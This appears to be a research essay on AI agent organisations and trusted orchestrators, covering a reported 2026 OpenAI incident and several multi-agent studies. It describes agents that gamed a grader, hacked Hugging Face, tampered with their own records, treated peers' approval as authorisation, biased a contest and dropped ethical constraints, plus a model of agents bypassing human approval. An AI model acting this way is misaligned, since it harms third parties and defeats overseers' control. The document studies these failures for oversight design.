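Anthropic also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to cooperate on building an online fantasy game in 12 hours. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most conflicts by rarely editing other agents' files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes into the finished code.

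In some groups, Anthropic named one agent chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. This made little difference, and all the games were poor. The result suggests that naming a leader isn't enough to produce coordination, but it doesn't test a trusted orchestrator, because the chief executive was the same model as its workers.

In the experiment where three agents had to translate one program into three different languages, many truces were orderly. The agents apologised, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a person to intervene. More capable models weren't always more peaceful. Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before making peace.

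In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to decide which language performed best. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust. The other two agents lost and gave up their assignments. The three assignments were incompatible, so some instructions had to fail, but the agents themselves decided which ones, using a contest that one of them had tried to bias. Similar workers at the booking firm might settle a conflict between faster pages and a lower hosting bill in the same way, and the orchestrator would see only that the conflict had ended. The orchestrator would have to make workers report conflicting instructions before they agreed on a solution.

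## What happened when OpenAI's agents organised themselves?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another during a cybersecurity test. They divided up the work and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had put any of the agents in charge. In its technical report, OpenAI describes this as the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation.

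The fullest account of how the agents organised is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they used its models for free, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

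The test, ExploitGym, asks each agent to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Some of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board they had set up. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

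Agents with impossible tasks all had a use for a general way to make the automated grader pass them. They believed the grader would read the records of their work and fail any agent that had cheated, but OpenAI's version did not do this. Many agents already had an answer that would have passed, so attacking the grader could not have improved their scores.

### A founder, a coordinator and recruiters

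The agent that started the main message board had concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About ten hours after the first message, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent the new agent a file of notes and handed over its own projects.

The newcomer reasoned that it should find a way to delegate and "not own everything". It began to assign work to other agents and became the board's main coordinator, though it had no official authority over them. The founder's notes and its own large budget probably helped. The budget let it keep a project going after other agents had used up theirs.

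Wijk and colleagues estimate that the coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became busier. These figures are uncertain because they come from comparing two different ways of identifying an assignment. Agents that took the coordinator's assignments often passed parts of them on, so its influence went beyond its own messages. Of 30 agents sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. With a sample that small, the true share could be from about 15% to 50%.

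Some of the work required agents to risk their own results. For example, to learn how the grader behaved, the group needed an agent to finish its run and leave behind something that would report back. The coordinator put long-running agents in charge of such projects and told them to recruit agents with little budget left.

The recruiters could be insistent. One agent promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the first agent had already spoilt its chance of passing and that the result would help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent, which had earlier reasoned, "We should obey collective," appears to have run the experiment, although the investigators could not confirm this.

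The hierarchy was loose, however, and the coordinator did not lead the attack on Hugging Face. The founder had prompted the search for a way in, another agent found one, and others then took over directing the attack. The original coordinator gave out some assignments, looking for a link to its own projects, and seemed to lose interest when there was none.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the attack's leading coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside the group shut them down. Activity then fell sharply, but this doesn't show how much the group depended on its leaders, because it also lost many ordinary members and the attack had produced little of use.

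### Holds, vetoes and signatures

Hundreds of agents working on the same files and systems could easily undo one another's work, so they developed conventions to prevent this. An agent could post "HOLD" to ask others to wait or "VETO" to stop a proposal. Some shared resources had an "owner", the only agent that was supposed to change them.

In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace it. It looked up what another agent had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown for vetoes, and restored the file when none came. The owner later returned and thanked it.

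At other times, the conventions failed. One agent announced a riskier plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object, too little time for anyone to respond. Other agents ignored requests to pause, and one complained that someone had changed its work despite a hold.

Agents could also post under one another's names. After one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action, some began adding digital signatures to important messages. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

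The group had therefore developed its own versions of an orchestrator's three jobs and used them to serve an aim that OpenAI had not given it. Some agents planned and handed out work, some tested what others had produced, and a hold or a veto could block an action.

### Why agents joined, and who refused

The investigators used AI agents to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons. These were among the most relevant:

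| Reason in the agent's own reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Get information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gain access or infrastructure that the group could share | 66 |
| Look around for anything useful | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| Help other agents or strengthen the group | 21 |

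Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications closely. If they are roughly right, assignments explain only part of the recruitment, because most agents joined expecting the attack to help with a problem they already had, and the coordinators mainly organised willing agents. The group met several of the conditions that make collusion easy, since its members were mostly copies of one model with the same objective and an open communication channel.

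Agents still often helped one another without benefiting themselves. They shared discoveries freely, and some used the last of their budgets to pass on what they knew. The investigators did not notice any agents trying to rely on others' work while contributing nothing.

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack grew soon joined it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that the target was out of scope but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were "doing it". Anderson also highlights an agent that justified continuing by citing the others' actions.

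Agents could treat a message from a peer as permission. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and carried on, although the other agent had no more right to approve the action than it did.

A few agents read the board, concluded that the activity was unethical and left. Another kept using stolen access but decided not to shut down or delete any of Hugging Face's machines. One agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. A second agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, although this agent had probably taken part in breaking into the company. The first agent complied with the veto.

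No agent in the roughly 1,300 records reported the problem to a human, and a search of all the records found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. According to the AI agent that analysed these cases, some agents thought that reporting was not their task and others saw no easy way to do it. Some raised the problem on the message board instead, as if the group were the proper authority. A firm that relies on well-behaved workers to object would therefore need to give them somewhere to report problems and train them to use it.

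### Training agents to work for other agents

OpenAI trains its frontier models to work in teams. A model with the official collaboration tool can launch a few subagents, give them parts of a task and exchange information with them. OpenAI had trained the internal model behind most of the attack partly to improve this kind of collaboration.

OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of this training. In rare cases, an agent without the tool left a note in a shared system, sometimes only as a reminder to itself. Other agents found such notes and began using the same system to communicate. Training then reinforced this behaviour. Over one of the training runs that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to agents that should not have had it, rose sharply.

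This explains why the agents communicated, but not why so many of them did what others asked. Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents may have read requests on the board as instructions. One researcher told them that the agents' training in collaboration could explain this, but the question was outside the scope of their investigation.

The idea is plausible because a subagent normally receives its task from another model and does well by carrying it out. If it learns to follow any agent that assigns work, rather than only the one entitled to, it will also follow an agent it doesn't know on a message board. But many assignments in July also served the interests of the agents that accepted them, which could explain much of their cooperation without any learned deference. Separating the two explanations would require models that differ only in whether they were trained on subagent work, and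 neither investigation had these.

Deference would be a particular problem for a trusted orchestrator, because the arrangement depends on workers following another model's instructions. At the booking firm, a worker that readily obeys the orchestrator might just as readily obey a fellow worker that tells it to release some code. A digital signature would help only if the worker already knew which signature belonged to the orchestrator. In July, the signatures could show that two messages came from the same agent, but they couldn't prove official authority because no agent had any.

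OpenAI admits that its agents are "not thoroughly discerning about whom they collaborate with". It is now building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

### A second chain of command

The incident involved no trusted orchestrator, so it did not test one. The test software gave each agent a separate task, and no model held the overall task, assigned the parts or reviewed the work. The incident does show that workers can develop their own chain of command, and nothing in their behaviour suggests that having an official one would prevent this.

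The collective aim was also visible in this case. Individual agents wrote about deceiving the grader in their messages and reasoning, and the coordinator organised projects around it. An inspector that read this material could have found evidence of the aim. There may be no such evidence when an organisation acquires a larger aim that none of its members has adopted. But the agents that held the aim here were workers, so good evidence about an orchestrator's own aims would have revealed nothing about theirs.

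Something similar could happen at the booking firm on a smaller scale. Suppose the orchestrator tells three workers to halve page load times without raising the hosting bill, which turns out to be impossible. One of them leaves a note in the shared code asking for ideas. A fourth worker, with a large budget and little to do, replies and starts dividing up the work of finding ways to make the timing test report better numbers. All four keep sending the orchestrator ordinary progress reports, but much of the work now follows the fourth worker's plan instead of the orchestrator's.

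A good planner could remove part of the motive by accepting "this can't be done" as an answer. OpenAI says hard tasks without a safe exit were a main cause of the incident. It is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping.

OpenAI had also switched off or left out several safeguards. Its monitors, which read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, did not run on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI made that judgement afterwards, and it had tuned at least the monitors in its review to behaviour it already knew about.

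Another safeguard is closer to what an orchestrator would do. In some of its products, OpenAI has a second model review risky actions before they take effect. OpenAI ran this reviewer on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. This evidence is encouraging but preliminary, because the reviewer was not in use during the incident and the agents had no reason to disguise their actions from it.

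Detecting a problem would not have been enough by itself. OpenAI's staff had much of the relevant information weeks before the attack, but it did not reach the people who could have acted on it. A team there noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to agents using an improvised message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The leaders who handled a further incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its importance.

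In *OpenAI Thought It Was Testing Agents. It Had Founded an Organization*, Garicano (2026) argues that nobody can align an organisation one agent at a time. He describes the coordinator as the boss and instigator of the incident. This overstates its role, since it sent a minority of the assignments and did not lead the attack. His broader claim is also stronger than this case can support, because most of the agents were willing to cheat before they met the group. Training each agent to stop when its task was impossible might have prevented most of what followed. The agent that dropped its objection after a peer posted "GO" is better evidence for his view, because the group changed that agent's behaviour.

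*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, a blog post, takes the opposite position, treating the incident as a problem of systems more than of alignment and objecting to commentary that describes the agents in strongly human terms. One of OpenAI's results gives the systems view some support. In a test created after the incident, agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions of OpenAI's public products.

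OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the intrusion mainly as a security issue and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that this does not go far enough. He thinks OpenAI still treats the problem as mostly prosaic, and he criticises its technical report for including almost none of the models' reasoning.

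The two views are compatible. Stricter instructions and isolation would probably have prevented this attack, but the serious forms of unauthorised communication were already increasing during training. A trusted orchestrator would be a system-level safeguard, and it would have to deal with whatever habits its workers had learned in training.

### Using AI to read the records

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, which are records of what an agent did and wrote, including its reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, tokens being the word fragments that models read and write. The message board held 1.2 million entries, most of them pieces of files. This was too much for a small team to read, so they gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed subagents of their own. The computing for the analysis cost roughly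 $400,000, or about $300 per transcript.

The investigators needed a nearly complete collection of transcripts to understand how the agents had organised. Their first two visits gave them about 285 transcripts, which covered around 30% of the relevant activity. They thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the group's projects. On the third visit, they used a broader search to select about 1,200 transcripts and learned that it was an agent's name and usually meant the coordinator. An orchestrator that reads only a sample of its workers' records could miss an unofficial leader in the same way.

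To check that the new collection was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and had an AI agent look for the author of each. It traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely source. This check is useful because a person can inspect the result without reading everything the AI read.

Other parts of the analysis were less reliable. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the agents' tampering with records of their own actions. A later search specifically for tampering led to at least 96 transcripts with clear evidence of it, but still missed some cases.

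The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One agent had used stolen access to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's private code, under a harmless-sounding description. The AI agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A second AI agent reviewing the case suggested that even this account might be too harsh, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The reviewer, like the group's members, treated the group's approval as an excuse.

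GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no specific case of it lying to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors. They also say that without the model, the investigation would have been impossible in the time available.

A small trusted orchestrator would face the same choice. It could read a little of its workers' output itself, or ask stronger, untrusted models to read the rest and depend on their summaries. Even the investigators, who were capable and knew something had gone wrong, had to accept much of what their AI readers reported.

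Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested how well five models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, detect misconduct in agents' records. The records came from a METR collection in which people had already labelled the bad behaviour. When the models wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless records, the strongest ones caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. Researchers had staged most of the sandbagging, typically by telling a model to sabotage its task and then removing the instruction from its reasoning, so the sandbagging result may not carry over to a model that hides its ability for its own purposes.

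Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to examine the records. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they followed METR's wording as closely as possible to keep their results comparable. An operator that relies on outside models as auditors would have to allow for such refusals.

The auditors raised more false alarms when they tried harder to catch every case. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are unsuitable where catching nearly all misconduct is vital, but very useful for estimating how common misconduct is. In the earlier example of the booking firm, raising the false-alarm rate from 2% to 5% would increase the number of false alarms from about 200 to about 500, while the number of real ones would stay at four.

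An auditor's flags can be used to estimate how common misconduct is if its error rates are known, even though it may be wrong about any particular record. If it catches 80% of bad records and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, the true share of bad records is about (f − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), where f is the share of all records it flags. If it flags 11%, for example, about 8% are bad. The method works poorly when misconduct is very rare. If five in 10,000 subtasks were harmful, the auditor would flag 5.04% of all subtasks, compared with 5% if none were, and a tiny error in the assumed false-alarm rate would hide the difference.

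## Can an organisation seek resources when no part of it intends to?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had an aim, but an organisation might also gather more computing power and access than its task needs without any of its members intending it.

Direct evidence on this question is scarce. The closest experiment tested whether teams of agents keep to ethical standards that the same model follows when working alone.

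### Teams that behave worse than their members

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running the same model. Ten tasks were for a simulated consultancy and two for a simulated software team. In every task, the most profitable solution conflicted with ethical behaviour.

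The consultancy tasks resemble cases in which US federal agencies took action against companies. In one task, a bank wants to earn more from consumer loans and mentions that its most profitable customers include poorer households and minority communities, who often extend their loans or pay late fees. In the team version, managers, specialists and interns email one another, and a communication director writes the final proposal. In the single-agent version, the agent receives a list of the same roles and simulates a discussion between them.

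AI graders gave each proposal an ethics score and a business score, both from 1 to 7. The ethics score used eight questions about issues such as discrimination and privacy, adapted from the constitution that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow. The business score covered qualities such as originality, detail, savings and speed.

For the software tasks, Shen and colleagues ran the finished programs and measured the results:

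| Task | Business measure | Ethics measure |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend 50 news articles | Total views | Share of articles containing misinformation |
| Decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | Average cost per patient | Share of sepsis cases missed |

In the news data, false articles attracted more views on average. In the hospital data, treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

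With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents, on average. In the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on the seven-point ethics scale. They refused more often, and refusals received close to full marks for ethics. Leaving out refusals reduced the gap to 2.27 points, so they explain only about a fifth of the original gap.

In the loan task, a single agent refused to target vulnerable customers and proposed services to improve their finances instead. It scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. A team proposed looking for customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000, selling them loans designed to be refinanced after 18 months, and preparing documents to defend the strategy to regulators. The team scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

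People also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. They judged what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, so cautious wording earned no credit. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38. The AI graders gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were not ethics specialists, but their scores make it unlikely that bias in the AI graders alone explains the gap.

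The business scores are harder to interpret because the grading instructions penalised a proposal for switching to a different or more ethical problem. A single agent that offered the bank an ethical alternative therefore lost business marks for doing so.

### Dropped constraints and ignored objections

Shen and colleagues read the agents' transcripts and found two main reasons for the gap. The first was that a manager split the task into parts, and any constraint it left out of a worker's instructions tended to disappear. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those assigned a web search or a financial projection usually just completed it.

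In one run of the news task, the team's brief limited misinformation to 5% of the recommended articles. The team's documentation set a looser target of 20%, but the team's code ranked articles higher if they were more likely to be false. The result was 88% misinformation and 4.1 million views. A single agent's program also broke the limit, with 20% misinformation and 2.7 million views.

Different agents had written the documentation and the code, and neither noticed the contradiction. The code may have been an honest mistake, since putting suspicious articles first would make sense in a tool for fact-checkers. In a shorter account of the study, Shen and colleagues write that the software teams had "no agent tracking the system-level ethics goal".

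The second reason was that objections had little effect. In the consultancy, agents concentrating on their own tasks ignored emails that raised ethical concerns, then stopped writing to the senders. The agent writing the proposal therefore heard mainly from agents that had carried on with their tasks. In the software team, one agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had built a more balanced system, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict.

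An orchestrator could also leave out a limit on resources when it delegates a task. The booking firm's engineers asked for faster pages without a higher hosting bill. If the orchestrator tells a worker only to make the pages faster, the worker may add servers, which would raise the bill. A second worker might object, but that would achieve little if the orchestrator read only finished work.

Adding a manager did not solve the problem. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and varying roles, connections and chains of command. Structure had little effect overall, and hierarchies scored slightly lower on both business and ethics. This is some evidence against Waites's view that a good structure can produce reliable results from unreliable members, although these teams did not use Waites's method of hiding information from a checker.

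The study did not test a dedicated trusted orchestrator. Its managers ran the same model as their workers, and none had the specific job of protecting the constraints. Shen and colleagues say that simple reviews did not close the gap, but they give no results for those tests and leave monitor agents to future work.

### A newer model narrowed the gap in some tasks

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model that Anthropic had evaluated specifically for safety when acting as an agent. The table shows the teams' average score minus the single agents' average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

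| Setting | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the ethics gap almost disappeared, but so did the teams' business advantage. In the news task, both single agents and teams recommended less misinformation than before, and the gap between them stayed the same. Better training of the individual model therefore improved the teams' behaviour, but it did not reliably make a team as ethical as a single agent.

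Working in a team doesn't always make a model less ethical. Most comparisons with OpenAI's GPT models showed no ethics gap between single agents and teams. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams. GPT-5-mini teams were less effective than single agents because they often failed to send emails in the right format. Scoring with a separate rubric based on OpenAI's published rules showed an ethics gap in only some scenarios.

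Other attempts to produce harmful drift have also run into difficulty. *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a simulated company whose agents behaved too well to produce such drift in several early scenarios, partly because the evidence was easy to see and their instructions encouraged honesty. Once every role could read the same lasting memo, the company behaved "like a group editing one note". A shared memo might keep an orchestrator from losing track of a budget limit, but it would remove some of the protection gained by limiting each worker's context.

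Shen and colleagues measured ethics, not power-seeking, so their scores don't show whether a team acquired computing or access it didn't need. Their results do show how a team can stop following a constraint that its members would follow alone. Without that constraint, an organisation still needs a reason to keep growing, and the way the orchestrator rewards its workers can provide one.

### Rewarding the work that is easy to measure

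In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed employees who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) summarises their result: strong incentives for a measurable activity can draw effort away from other valuable ones.

Suppose a worker at the booking firm can take 100 steps per work cycle. Each step spent on its assigned jobs earns one point. A step spent looking for unused servers to switch off would save the firm money but earn no points. If the worker acts only to maximise its points, it will spend all 100 steps on its jobs. It isn't trying to get extra servers, but it has no incentive to give them up. Even if the points for each job were doubled, it still wouldn't look for unused servers.

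The orchestrator could also reward low server use. But the easiest way to use fewer servers may be to run fewer tests, which could save the firm money but miss more faults. The firm would then need to measure faults too, and some might not appear for months.

Incentives change what an agent chooses. Selection can have a similar effect even when no agent changes what it chooses, because an organisation may copy what worked and discard what didn't. Brennan and colleagues model this with many copies of an agent. In each generation, the environment rewards every copy for the same choice, either completing a task or following a rule of conduct. The copies that made the rewarded choice reproduce, and the others disappear.

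If the environment always rewards pursuing the task, copies that always pursue it grow fastest. If the environment instead rewards following the rule in 20% of generations, a population that always pursues the task dies out the first time this happens. The population grows fastest in the long run when 80% of its copies pursue the task and 20% follow the rule. A copy in that mixture is rewarded only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80% for one that always pursues the task.

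The exact match between rewards and behaviour depends on the model's assumptions, including that copies making the wrong choice leave no successors. A real orchestrator would rarely be that strict, but the model shows why copying can spread behaviour that nobody intended to encourage. At the booking firm, the orchestrator largely determines which habits its workers keep.

### Three per cent a cycle

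Suppose each of the firm's 20 workers starts with 100 units of computing per cycle. Ten workers always request exactly what they used last time. The other ten add 3% in case a job takes longer than expected. An exact request runs short in one cycle out of ten, and that worker's job fails. The orchestrator then tells the worker to add a 3% margin, as the more reliable workers do. On average, about three of the original ten still make exact requests after 12 cycles, and fewer than one does after 24.

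The workers also use their margins, perhaps by running more tests or keeping more data in fast memory. Their next requests therefore start from the full amount they received last time. When their jobs succeed, the orchestrator renews the larger budgets, and the workers add another 3%. Once all 20 workers do this, the total grows as follows, counting from a plan of 100 units each:

| Cycle | Units per worker | Total units | Increase since last cycle | Increase over original plan |
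|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 2,000 | – | – |
| 1 | 103.0 | 2,060 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 109.3 | 2,185 | 3% | 9.3% |
| 4 | 112.6 | 2,251 | 3% | 12.6% |
| 12 | 142.6 | 2,852 | 3% | 42.6% |
| 24 | 203.3 | 4,066 | 3% | 103.3% |

If the orchestrator rejects any increase of more than 5% since the last cycle, it will never reject one of these requests, although the total doubles in 24 cycles. If it rejects any budget more than 10% above the original plan, it will stop the growth at the fourth cycle. In general, if the budget grows by g per cycle, a limit of L above the plan takes effect at the first cycle n for which (1 + g)^n > 1 + L. At 1% growth per cycle, the 10% limit would take effect at the tenth cycle, while the 5% check would still never reject a request.

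The limit works only if the original plan stays in place. Suppose the engineers investigate at the fourth cycle, find nothing alarming, and adopt the current total as the new plan. If they do the same every four cycles, they will have approved a doubling after six reviews.

No worker in this example seeks computing resources for their own sake, and the orchestrator isn't trying to expand the firm. But the orchestrator is the main source of the selection, because it spreads the 3% margin by correcting workers whose jobs fail, and makes each increase permanent by renewing it. Replacing all 20 workers would achieve little if their replacements learned from the same orchestrator. Better evidence about the orchestrator's aims might not reveal the problem, because the orchestrator is trying to complete the jobs the engineers gave it.

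Comparing the total with the original plan shows that it grew, but not whether the growth was wasteful. By the fourth cycle, the firm may have 12% more bookings and need the extra computing. The system's logs would show that the workers used all of it, but not whether the additional tests were worth running. The orchestrator would probably have to ask the workers. An honest worker might defend the tests because they found a few faults, and a second worker with the same habit would probably agree.

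The orchestrator could look for evidence that doesn't come from the workers. It could use sales records to calculate computing use per booking, although a useful new feature might also raise that figure. It could also cut the budgets of a few randomly chosen workers and see whether more jobs failed. That would show which workers needed their full budgets to finish, but the orchestrator would still have to judge whether the finished work had become worse.

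### Is this just ordinary misalignment?

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to continue regardless of which agents carry out the steps. Its everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one member to leave.

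In Critch's main story, companies hand their management over to AI systems to keep up with competitors. The companies trade more and more with one another and less for people's benefit, until they use up resources that people need to survive. The story ends the same way whether companies automate managers or engineers first, because competition eliminates those that fall behind. Critch compares competition to a control loop, a mechanism that keeps a system on course, but advises against treating such a process as an agent. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains that the important decisions in these cases depend more on roles and market structure than on particular agents.

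The growth in the booking firm's budget fits this description on a small scale. It doesn't depend on any particular worker, and it would resume if one worker requested less for a while and then failed a job. Critch's view suggests changing the renewal rule instead of looking for a culprit.

Paul Christiano replied that the AI systems in Critch's story are misaligned in the ordinary sense, because they know they could do something much better for the people they serve but don't do it. He considers it a standard example of misalignment when a system keeps its board happy with each decision while moving further from what the board really wants. Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree, and that each board had accepted a little less control because its competitors were doing the same.

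If the orchestrator can see that the total is doubling unnecessarily and doesn't tell the engineers, Christiano's description fits, and better alignment would help. But if it compares each request only with the previous one, either because the engineers told it to or because it can't keep track of 24 cycles of records, it could be entirely willing to help and still approve every increase. This is a particular risk if the operators trust the orchestrator because it is weak, since the same weakness could prevent it from noticing the trend.

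### Decisions that most members reject

A group can also reach a decision that most of its members think is wrong. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss this problem in *Group Agency* (2011). Suppose the orchestrator should buy more servers only if bookings will rise and the existing servers are nearly full. It asks three workers:

| Worker | Will bookings rise? | Are the servers nearly full? | Should the firm buy more? |
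|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the orchestrator takes a vote on the first two questions and reasons from the answers, it will buy the servers, even though two of the three workers think it shouldn't. This can happen even if all three workers are honest and well informed. If the orchestrator never asks the third question, perhaps because it has divided the analysis into small parts, it won't discover that two of them disagree with its decision.

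List and Pettit argue that some groups count as agents in their own right. To keep its judgements consistent, a group sometimes has to act on a view that most of its members don't hold. But one unnecessary purchase does not make the booking firm a resource-seeking agent. Such mistakes would add up to steady growth only if they tended in the same direction, for example because the orchestrator reconsidered refusals more often than approvals.

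### Waiting for approval alone but not together

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents can resist oversight as a group even when each would accept it alone. It calls an agent corrigible if the agent expects to do at least as well by waiting for a human's approval as by acting immediately or switching itself off.

An agent may want to wait for a human's decision because it isn't sure whether its action would help. The human knows the action's true value and can block a harmful action, but sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the agent's beliefs about the value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the human is. The agent is corrigible only if |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β), so it is more willing to defer when it is uncertain about its action and trusts the human's judgment.

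Agrawal and colleagues describe two agents that each control an advertising campaign. Both σ and β are 1, so the limit on |μ| is 0.5. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. If the other campaign is certain not to run, each agent narrowly prefers to wait, by 0.49 to 0.48.

If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget and gets 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. Suppose the first agent expects the second to launch without permission. Its own options now look like this:

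| First agent's choice | What can happen | Value it expects |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Both campaigns run | −0.10 |
| Wait | The human runs both, or only the second | −0.18 |
| Switch off | Only the second runs | −0.48 |

Each agent reasons that launching is the least bad option, because the human might run only the other campaign. The only pure Nash equilibrium, a pair of definite choices from which neither agent would benefit by switching alone, is for both to launch.

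The result does not require selfish agents, since both agents and the human receive the same payoff and the agents disagree only about which campaign is better. The formula also shows that the agents need not start so close to the limit of 0.5. With the same set-up, both launching remains an equilibrium whenever each agent values its own campaign at more than 0.3 and the other's at the corresponding negative amount, although waiting may also be an equilibrium.

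The simplified model has one human overseer, whom both agents can bypass. The agents choose at the same time and can't communicate. Their beliefs are fixed, and each knows the other's. Agrawal and colleagues note that discussion or taking turns could reduce the problem or make it worse.

They also prove that any number of individually corrigible agents remain corrigible as a group when the values of their actions add together. At the booking firm, two workers sharing one limited budget would be in a position like the advertising agents', because spending on one project would change the value of the other. Giving them separate budgets might make both more willing to wait for approval.

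A weak orchestrator could make deference harder. If it took the human's place and the workers believed β was 2, the limit on |μ| would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. Even an advertising agent acting alone would then no longer wait. The workers would stop deferring because they were confident that they knew better than their overseer, whether or not they wanted power.

### Does some part have to represent the aim?

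Anderson argues that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, for three reasons:

- **Formation:** An agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources, so it has more reason to recruit others.
- **Drift:** If members of a group acquire new goals, the more ambitious ones may spread further because they give agents more reason to seek influence.
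- **Selection:** When operators or chance events remove some groups, the ones that survive tend to be more persistent and harder to detect.

OpenAI unknowingly cleared the first message board its agents had set up, and the agents later set up another. But Anderson notes that this group kept the fairly unambitious goal of getting answers to its tests. He considers the argument about how goals drift more speculative than the one about how groups form, and says it is unclear whether ambitious goals spread more easily.

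Anderson's argument starts with agents that already have their own goals, but the budget of the booking firm's workers can grow even if they have none. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, separates these two routes to gathering resources. An agent may work out that resources would help it achieve almost any goal, or natural selection may favour gathering resources without that reasoning. The 3% margin is closer to the second route, except that the orchestrator does the selecting.

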